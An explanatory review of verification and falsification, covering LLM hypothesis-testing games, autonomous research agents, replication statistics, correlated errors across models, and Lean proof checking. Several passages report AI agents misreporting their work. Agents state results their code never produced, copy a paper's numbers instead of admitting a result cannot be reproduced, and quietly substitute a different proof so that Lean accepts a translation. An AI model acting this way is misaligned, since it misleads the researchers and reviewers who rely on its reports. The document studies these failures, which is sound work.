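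| Increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no" |
| Even numbers | Increasing numbers | Either 1-2-3, which gets a "yes", or 6-4-2, which gets a "no" |

In the first row, only a set that breaks the guess can refute it, while in the second, only a set that fits the guess can. Wason's rule was very broad, so his players' guesses usually belonged in the first row. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their rules are generally broad too, but several rules in their test set, such as "all end with 1", are quite narrow. Their models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

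### Games that need a refutation

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) addresses Klayman and Ha's objection with games in which the first guess is likely to be too narrow. The player sees three words and has to find the category they share. If the answer is "animal", the words might all be vertebrates. A player who guesses "vertebrate" and proposes three more vertebrates will always be told that they fit, and can discover the mistake only by trying a non-vertebrate such as a beetle. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

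GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games, and GPT-5-Nano did worst, with 12%. The best model that didn't reason before answering won 41%. Models that mostly tested words fitting their own guess tended to lose. Such words made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. GPT-5.2-Chat's share was about 20% in the games it won and 50% in those it lost.

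Some of this link is built into the games, which reward tests that break the guess. The link is also incomplete, since GPT-OSS-20B ran even fewer tests that fit its guess than GPT-5.2-Chat did, but won fewer games. A player also needs good guesses to test, and stronger models often lost after turning to rules about the words' spelling instead of their meaning. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had considered at least one spelling rule, such as all the words starting with the same letter.

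Bertolazzi and colleagues also had each model judge its own games in a separate conversation. Some judges made mistakes, but in a sample that a person checked, these mistakes had no clear effect on who won. Newer models have since replaced most of the twelve, so a score of 75% in early 2026 doesn't show what the best systems can do now.

A game of this kind is much easier than research in one respect, because the player gets a clear yes or no after every test. A more recent paper, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested eight combinations of models and software on 100 research problems from published papers. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent had to plan a study, run it, write it up and then review its own report. For 70 of the problems, the agent got no feedback from its environment on whether it was getting closer to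 an answer.

Fei and colleagues identified 45 kinds of failure in the 800 runs. They trace them to one weakness: agents don't reliably compare what they have written with what they found, revise it when it doesn't hold up, or ask whether their approach was sound. For example, an agent might report a result that its own code had not produced. A model labelled most of the runs, and its labels matched those of experts fairly well on a sample of 50. The experts agreed with each other less about failures of judgement than about failures visible in the files, so the claim that one weakness explains the failures is less secure than the individual mismatches between code and report.

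Fei and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models because it recurred in all eight combinations of model and software. But their design doesn't separate the two very well, because six of the combinations used the same program, Claude Code, and no model ran on more than one program. They also say they did not test whether better software around the model could make up for the weakness. POPPER is software of that kind, since it makes a model propose tests even when the model wouldn't do so by itself.

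### A falsification-first standard

If agents seldom attack their own conclusions, journals could require them to. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that any scientific claim made with an agent's help and without a new experiment should come with a record of serious attempts to disprove it. The agent would look for other explanations and check whether the result depends on the sample, the outcome measure, or an arbitrary choice in the analysis. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to challenge it.

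Fa and Culjak's reason is that agents have made it very easy to produce a convincing analysis. When an agent writes software, each attempt passes or fails its tests, so bad versions get rejected. When it analyses a fixed set of data, further attempts mostly add to the explanations the data can support. To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both had to use methods an epidemiologist could defend.

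Both agents produced what they were asked for. The first found that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found an increase of 0.0005 points per nanomole, with a p-value of 0.855. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the agents used different units. Over 10 nanomoles, the second agent's estimate is an increase of 0.005 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.050 to an increase of 0.060. The first agent's result lies inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. An effect that small would hardly matter on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The experiment shows how easily an agent can present the same data as support for opposite conclusions, which is worrying, but the second agent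 did not refute the first.

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent which can analyse data at almost no cost can also attack its own analysis at almost no cost. That is plausible for the computing, since all the FalsifyBench experiments together cost about $150. Deciding what a failed check means is harder to automate. If an agent runs twenty independent checks on a true claim, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will probably go off. Somebody must then decide whether the claim or the check is at fault, which is Duhem's problem again. Reviewers who took every alarm seriously would reject a lot of good work, but the checks couldn't falsify anything if authors could dismiss any alarm.

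If authors must show attempted refutations, they also have a reason to choose weak ones. An agent that wants its paper accepted could run fifty checks that the claim was sure to pass, and the record would look thorough. Having the reviewer's agent choose the checks reduces this risk, though two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw. It would help more if the author had to estimate, before each check, how likely a false claim would be to fail, since a reviewer could then discount the easy checks.

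Agents can't yet remove the largest burden of testing a claim, which is collecting new data. Fa and Culjak criticise POPPER for only reanalysing existing data, and want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations. An agent can reanalyse the health survey overnight, but the survey alone can't show whether vitamin D reduces depression, because people who are already depressed may spend less time in the sun. Researchers would have to give vitamin D to one randomly chosen group and a dummy pill to another, then wait to compare depression in the two groups.

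## What does replication add, and what can it miss?

Even a well-run trial of vitamin D could mislead if, by chance, the group that gets the vitamin includes more people who were going to recover anyway. A second team that recruits new volunteers is unlikely to have the same bad luck, so a result that several teams find separately deserves more trust than one from a single team. This reasoning works only if the teams don't share a mistake.

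### Same data or new data

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code, while replicability means getting a consistent result from new data gathered to answer the same question. An economist who runs a colleague's program on the colleague's spreadsheet and gets the published table has reproduced it. She now knows that the table came from that spreadsheet, but she would get the same table if the colleague had made up the numbers. To replicate the finding, she would have to survey new people.

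The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) also defines a finding as robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give similar results. A finding can lack robustness, as when Fa and Culjak's two agents drew opposite conclusions from the same vitamin D survey.

The release summarises SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers checked claims from social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. They could get the data for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce results from 143 papers and matched 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. For papers whose original team had shared both data and code, those figures were 77% and 91%, so much of the problem was missing material. To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached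 the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses but found an effect of nearly the same size in only 34%.

### The arithmetic of a second result

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false. Their studies detect 80% of real effects (a power of 0.8) and give false positives for 5% of the false hypotheses. They will get 80 positive results from the true hypotheses and 50 from the false ones, so only 80 of the 130 positive results, or about 62%, are correct.

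Now other teams repeat all 130 studies with new data. Of the 80 true findings, 64 pass again, but only 2.5 of the 50 false ones do. A finding with two positive results is therefore true about 96% of the time. In general, if *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses, *w* the power and α the false-positive rate, the probability that a hypothesis is true after *k* positive results in a row is

$$\frac{R\,w^k}{R\,w^k + \alpha^k}$$

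In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used a calculation of this kind to argue that most published research findings are false. The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the power were 0.2 instead of 0.8, a single positive result would be right only 29% of the time.

The second study helps so much because a false hypothesis would have to pass both by chance. The calculation multiplies 5% by 5%, which is correct only if the studies are independent, as the witnesses who name a culprit must be.

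### How often findings replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues reported repeating 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large on average, and 13 (62%) replicated. In both projects, the replications found effects about half as large as those in the original studies.

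The newest and broadest results come from SCORE. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and 0.10 in the replications, which accounts for 1%. The New York Times (2026) reported that Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, thought the low replication rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

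The figure of one half is uncertain, partly because it depends on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other measures, and the thirteen rates ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which includes the original positive result in the test of whether it replicated. The team had 1,500 eligible papers to choose from, but could repeat only those for which it found researchers with the time, money and skills. Under the assumptions in the worked example, 51% of positive findings would replicate, which is close to SCORE's rate, but many other combinations of numbers would also fit that rate.

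### When a replication fails

A claim can still be true after a replication fails. In the worked example, 16 of the 80 true findings would fail the second test, along with 47.5 of the 50 false ones, so a finding that succeeds once and then fails has a 25% chance of being true. If the second study had a power of only 0.5, the chance would be 46%. A failed replication with low power is therefore poor evidence against the original claim.

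SCORE's replications look much stronger than this, with a median power of 99.6%, but that is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first published. Published effects tend to be too large, because a study of a small effect is more likely to reach significance, and so to be published, if chance has exaggerated the effect. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so it could easily miss a real but small effect.

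Conditions may also have changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. The new team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the volunteers' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the example matter to the claim, and the original team may never have said. A moderator is a circumstance that changes the size of an effect, and researchers may not know all the moderators of the effect they are studying.

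Some evidence suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the failed replications. In about 10% of SCORE's papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction from the original. If the true effect had been zero in every failed case, chance would have produced such reversals in at most about 2.5% of papers. Either some effects vary between settings, or one of the two studies contained a mistake.

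Hidden moderators are also a convenient excuse for a failed replication, so Popper's rule for rescuing theories applies to them. An author who blames the failure on students becoming more cynical since 2009 should predict that the effect will return among less cynical people.

### Errors that replicate

In September 2011, physicists working on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They repeated the measurement that autumn with a different pattern of pulses and got the same result. Both measurements were wrong mainly because a badly connected fibre-optic cable delayed a signal in their timing system. In 2012, ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory with its own timing equipment, measured the neutrinos and found that they travelled at about the speed of light.

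The repeat ruled out errors that came from the shape of the original pulses, but it couldn't expose an error in equipment that both measurements used. Similarly, repeating the vitamin D survey with new people would not rule out that depressed people get less sun. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a hidden cause.

Shared errors can undo most of the benefit of repetition. Suppose half of the false positives in the worked example come from a flaw in a questionnaire that every team uses, and this flaw produces a positive result each time. The other half come from chance, as before.

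| Positive results in a row | Probability of truth if errors are independent | Probability of truth if half of the false positives come from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 96% | 71% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 30% |

In the last column, more agreement eventually makes the finding less likely to be true. A study with a power of 0.8 misses a real effect one time in five, so ten successes out of ten would be surprising if the effect were real. The flawed questionnaire would produce them every time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why perfect agreement can be a reason to look for a common cause.

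### Repeated answers from one model

Self-consistency means taking a vote among one model's repeated answers to a question. The answers differ only because the model generates each token partly at random, so if it gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, that answer will almost certainly win a vote among fifty answers.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. The students asked each question 50 times. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The more consistently a model gave the same answer, the more often that answer was right, but the connection was weak. In 77% of cases on GPQA, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those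 cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who asked.

Some of these errors may have causes other than the model. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right only 48% of the time in this study, while OpenAI had reported about 66% on the same benchmark. The students wrote their own prompts, and Ding notes that a few questions seem to have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. The models date from 2025, so the error rates may be out of date. But even with newer models, checking whether a model agrees with itself wouldn't reveal an error that it repeats.

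### Answers from different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them is less like asking independent witnesses than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer to these questions 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

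Kim and colleagues found that when developers use one model to mark another's answers, the judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates stronger models, because it can't recognise a right answer that it would have missed.

Comparing models with random guessing slightly exaggerates the problem of shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even independent models might choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer is. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than these estimates predicted. However, the correction also removes some of the agreement that matters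 most here, because it attributes agreement to chance when a wrong answer attracts every model.

Tieman and Markou also looked for pairs of models whose errors are more independent. They measured the similarity of two models' answers to open-ended prompts by compressing them, because texts that share patterns take up less space compressed together than separately. On a scale where 0 is the expected level of shared error and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the least similar averaged 0.09. The difference is useful for choosing a panel, but even the least similar pairs did not make independent errors.

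Other researchers have estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. A standard formula for *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judged which of two responses was better. The correlation between different versions of Google's Gemini was about the same, at 0.40, so changing supplier made little difference. For six judges, the formula gives 1.9 votes, close to the paper's own estimate of 1.88. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand judges would count as only about 2.4 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar limit with a panel from seven families of models, where expanding the panel beyond five judges brought almost no benefit.

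Adding five weaker open models to the six leading ones raised the panel's evidence from the equivalent of 1.88 independent votes to 3.83, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns that more independent evidence doesn't always make the majority more accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can miss answers that individual models get right. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models of even moderate accuracy would have been right almost every time. But when several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

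The paper concludes that reliability must come from better models or outside sources, and that no way of combining the answers without supervision can recover what the group "knows". But it tested majority voting, which doesn't rule out every other method. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that a majority vote scored 52.2% and the best single model 55.6%, but a program trained to weigh the models' answers reached 60.3%. Training it requires questions with known answers, so this method still relies partly on an outside standard. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to checking answers by consensus between models, but it also treats independence of errors as the decisive condition.

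### Lopez-Paz's invariance test

Lopez-Paz proposes looking for what stays the same in a set of answers instead of counting votes. However often one source repeated that Berlin is the capital of France, people would reject the claim because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all contradict it. Drawing on Nozick's account of objectivity, he concludes that we should judge a claim by whether it holds across such sources. For a language model, he suggests varying the perspective from which it answers:

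1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives, including its reasoning.
3. Show it all of the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. Return this common core, or decline to answer if there isn't one.
5. If desired, train the model on the question and the common core.

In one of his examples, a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist consider a patient's symptoms. Suppose each suspects a different disease, but all three conclude that the patient is anaemic. A vote on the diagnosis would end in a three-way tie, while Lopez-Paz's procedure would keep the anaemia and drop the rest.

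This procedure is only a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it. Researchers have tested an earlier method that he helped to develop, called invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a prediction rule that is optimal in several settings at once. The idea is easiest to see in a small example, which we can describe in terms of a river. Rainfall raises the river, and the river's height determines how many residents phone the council. A forecaster wants to estimate the height from the rainfall and the calls. With suitable units, the best weights depend on *e*, the amount of random variation in a region:

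| *e* | Weight on rainfall, used alone | Weight on rainfall, used with calls | Weight on calls, used with rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Within any one region, using both gives more accurate estimates, so ordinary training would use both. But the weights learned in one region are wrong in another, while the rule based only on rainfall, the actual cause, is the same everywhere.

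Lopez-Paz concedes that there was only limited evidence that the method did better than ordinary training in practice. He hopes it will work better with language models because they write out their reasoning. The label "waterbird" doesn't show whether a classifier relied on the bird or on the water behind it, but a written explanation might. This only works if the explanation accurately records how the model reached its answer, and it may not.

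A test in Ding's study gives the general idea some support. Ding shuffled the order of the four options in 48 GPQA questions, which cannot change the right answer. The content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the figure for its smaller version was 35%. Some of the models' apparent confidence therefore came from an option's position in the list, which asking the same question fifty times in one order could not have revealed.

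It is easy to agree that the order of the options shouldn't matter, but much harder to agree on which perspectives should count. Suppose a user asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and the model includes a committed opponent of vaccines among its perspectives. The perspectives then no longer all share the well-supported answer, "no", so the procedure discards it. If the model leaves out the opponent because he is wrong, it has used its own answer to the question to choose the test. The model can also choose too narrow a range of perspectives. LatGPT might propose a bishop, a monk and a theologian, who would all say that the Earth stands still.

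Like Nozick, Lopez-Paz expects the choice of perspectives to improve through use, as the answers show which ones are worth considering. But scientists improve their choices partly in response to new observations, and a model questioning itself has none. He also acknowledges that a single model's perspectives are not independent sources. They can expose the effects of how a question is framed, but not an error that runs through the training text. To find such errors, he recommends using other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Other models are probably the weakest of the three, since leading models share so many errors.

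### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could also check research by repeating it. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them for 221 specific results. They removed titles and authors' names so the agents couldn't easily recall the published answers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right and fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% and 35.8%, partly because it often failed to get old code to run. On an earlier benchmark of the same kind, the best agent in 2024 completed 19% of the hardest tasks.

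These rates are not comparable with SCORE's. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that had come out the same each time they ran the code three times themselves, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The correct response to those ten was to report that the result could not be reproduced. The researchers then repeated the test with the published paper available, and again with the paper and an instruction to prefer analyses that matched it:

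| Correct responses (%) | No paper | With the paper | With the paper and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1 | 65.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100 | 90.0 | 60.0 |

When the agents could see the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate them. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the instruction for part of this. That fits Codex's results, but Claude Code did no worse with the instruction than with the paper alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten impossible tasks, but an agent that copies the answer provides no independent evidence. A journal could reduce the risk by giving the agent the paper's methods and withholding the results.

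Replication is harder to automate because it needs new data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on 39 replications in the social and behavioural sciences and, as in a real replication, does not give them the new data. It divides the work into three stages and awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints, so it can show where an attempt went wrong as well as whether it succeeded.

Predicting which findings will replicate would cost much less money than replicating them. But in SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right only 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, and none of three automated systems was consistently accurate. The project began in 2019, so the automated systems' results are weak evidence about current language models.

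## How do logic and engineering decide what counts as correct?

A mathematician can check a proof using only the proof itself, whereas researchers need new volunteers to check a finding in psychology. Every line of a proof has to follow from earlier lines or from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A computer can do this checking if the proof is detailed enough, so mathematics looks like the easiest field for anchoring an AI.

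### What a proof checker checks

Human reviewers can fail to verify a long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof after years of review. Hales and a large team then had a computer check it, finishing in 2014.

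A proof checker works only on theorems and proofs in a formal language. One of the most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user first defines an even number as one that equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*, and then gives the proof:

1. Suppose *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*.
2. Then *a* + *b* = (*m* + *m*) + (*n* + *n*).
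3. So *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*).
4. So *a* + *b* is even.

Lean's kernel, the fairly small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems it has already checked. Checking step 3 requires the laws for reordering and regrouping a sum. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the step looks or who wrote it. A user can make Lean accept a step without proof by typing "sorry", or add a new axiom, but other people can easily detect both.

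The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers produced a fix an hour after his report. The release notes from Lean (2026) state that a separately written checker did not have this bug, though it had a different one. Using both the kernel and the checker is safer than using either alone, but someone trying to fool them might exploit both bugs at once.

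### What it leaves open

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody formalising it mistakenly defines "prime" as "not divisible by 2". Then 1 and all the other odd numbers count as prime, so any even number *n* is the sum of the "primes" 1 and *n* − 1. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the statement follows from the definition. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the definition and know what a prime is.

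Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not be the one that the author wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They gave it a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a wrong proof, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The wrong proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The model returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it had replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation would wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

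This happens because the AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the result proves the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding another one. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must then check that translation against the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a far more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that they don't. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another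 17. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean code, once somebody has checked the formal statement. But Lean has checked only the weaker estimate, so mathematicians can't rely on the code if they want to use the stronger one in new work.

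*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also includes a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. The new result likewise concerns a method that must work on every possible text, so a mathematician can still check one definition, as with the primes.

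### 722 manuscripts

AI can produce proofs faster than people can read them carefully. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

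When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Only about 42% of the main results in its October release had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the October manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might be flawed.

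The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had formalised the argument exactly as written.

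Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was worried about the proofs Lean had not checked.

Outsiders can at least look for mistakes in these manuscripts. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians can't yet check OpenAI's claim.

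### Tarski's theorem and Gödel's

A proof checker tests whether a proof derives a statement from the axioms. Defining truth is more ambitious, because the definition must also cover true statements that no one can prove. Tarski showed that a language rich enough to describe its own sentences cannot contain a formula that picks out exactly the true ones.

The language of arithmetic is rich enough. It is officially only about numbers, but we can give every sentence a code number, and statements about these numbers then serve as statements about sentences. If ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code number of the sentence φ, a truth predicate would be a formula True(*x*) such that, for every sentence φ,

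$$\text{True}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \varphi$$

where the arrow means "if and only if". This is Tarski's schema about snow in symbols. His undefinability theorem, which *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states in its formal version, is that no formula of arithmetic satisfies the schema for every sentence of arithmetic.

The proof uses a sentence that denies its own truth. In English we can write "this sentence is false", but arithmetic has no word for "this", so the proof uses the diagonal lemma instead. *Walkthrough of definability of truth* explains that for any formula *F*(*x*), there is a sentence *G* that is true if and only if *F* holds of *G*'s code number. Quine wrote a similar sentence in English: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The sentence describes how to build a sentence, and following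 the description produces the same sentence.

The rest of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that True(*x*) is a formula of arithmetic that satisfies the schema for every sentence.
2. Then "not True(*x*)" is also a formula, so by the diagonal lemma there is a sentence *L* that holds if and only if True(⌜*L*⌝) does not.
3. By the schema, True(⌜*L*⌝) holds if and only if *L* does.
4. So True(⌜*L*⌝) holds if and only if it does not hold, which is impossible. There is no such formula.

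People often confuse this theorem with Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which is about proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the claim that a sentence has a proof from a given list of axioms. Applying the diagonal lemma to "has no proof" gives a sentence *G* that is true if and only if it has no proof from those axioms. Suppose the axioms prove only true sentences. If they proved *G*, then *G* would be true and so would have no proof, which is a contradiction. So they don't prove *G*, which means *G* is true. They don't prove its denial either, because that is false. Logicians later showed that it is enough to assume the axioms are consistent, as long as they cover basic arithmetic and a program could list them. Adding *G* to the axioms doesn't help, because the longer list has an unprovable sentence of its own.

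Gödel's limit on what a list of axioms can prove is closely related to Tarski's limit on what a language can define. Arithmetic can define "provable from these axioms" but can't define "true", so the provable sentences can't be exactly the true ones. If the axioms prove nothing false, some true sentence can't be proved from them.

Tarski's theorem rules out defining truth for an AI within the system's own language, if that language is at least as rich as arithmetic and follows ordinary logic. No definition written in such a language can be right about all of the language's sentences, including those about the definition. A definition in a richer language, like Tarski's own, avoids this problem but can't serve as a general test, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic is true.

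The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from testing individual claims. A program can confirm that 17 is prime, and a doctor can find out whether a patient has pneumonia, without a formula that defines truth for every sentence. Very few of the claims people want an AI to get right refer to their own truth.

### A probability that describes itself

By Tarski's theorem, a language can't contain its own truth predicate. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" by replacing truth with probability. A language can contain a symbol for a function *P* that gives a probability to each of its sentences, including sentences about *P*.

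Ideally, *P* would describe itself exactly. If it gave some sentence a probability of 0.7, it would give probability 1 to the statement that it did so. This is impossible for much the same reason as before. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *G* that is true if and only if *P* gives *G* a probability below 1. If *P* does give *G* a probability below 1, then it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so. That statement is equivalent to *G*, so *P* must also give *G* probability 1. If *P* instead gives *G* probability 1, then it gives probability 0 to the statement that *G*'s probability is below 1, so it must also give *G* probability 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

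Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for slightly less. For any fractions *a* and *b*,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

If the probability *P* assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, *P* assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The fractions can be as close together as we like, so *P* can represent its own values to any number of decimal places, though not exactly.

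Suppose a sentence *S* is true if and only if *P*(*S*) is below 0.3. If *P*(*S*) were above 0.3, *P* would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to *S*. If *P*(*S*) were below 0.3, *P* would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 1 to *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so *P*(*S*) must be exactly 0.3. Under the exact rule, *P* would then assign probability 1 to *P*(*S*) being 0.3 and therefore 0 to *S*, which is also a contradiction. Under the weaker rule, *P* assigns probability 1 to *P*(*S*) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to its being just below 0.3, which is consistent. Christiano and colleagues proved that some *P* satisfies the weaker rule for all sentences at once.

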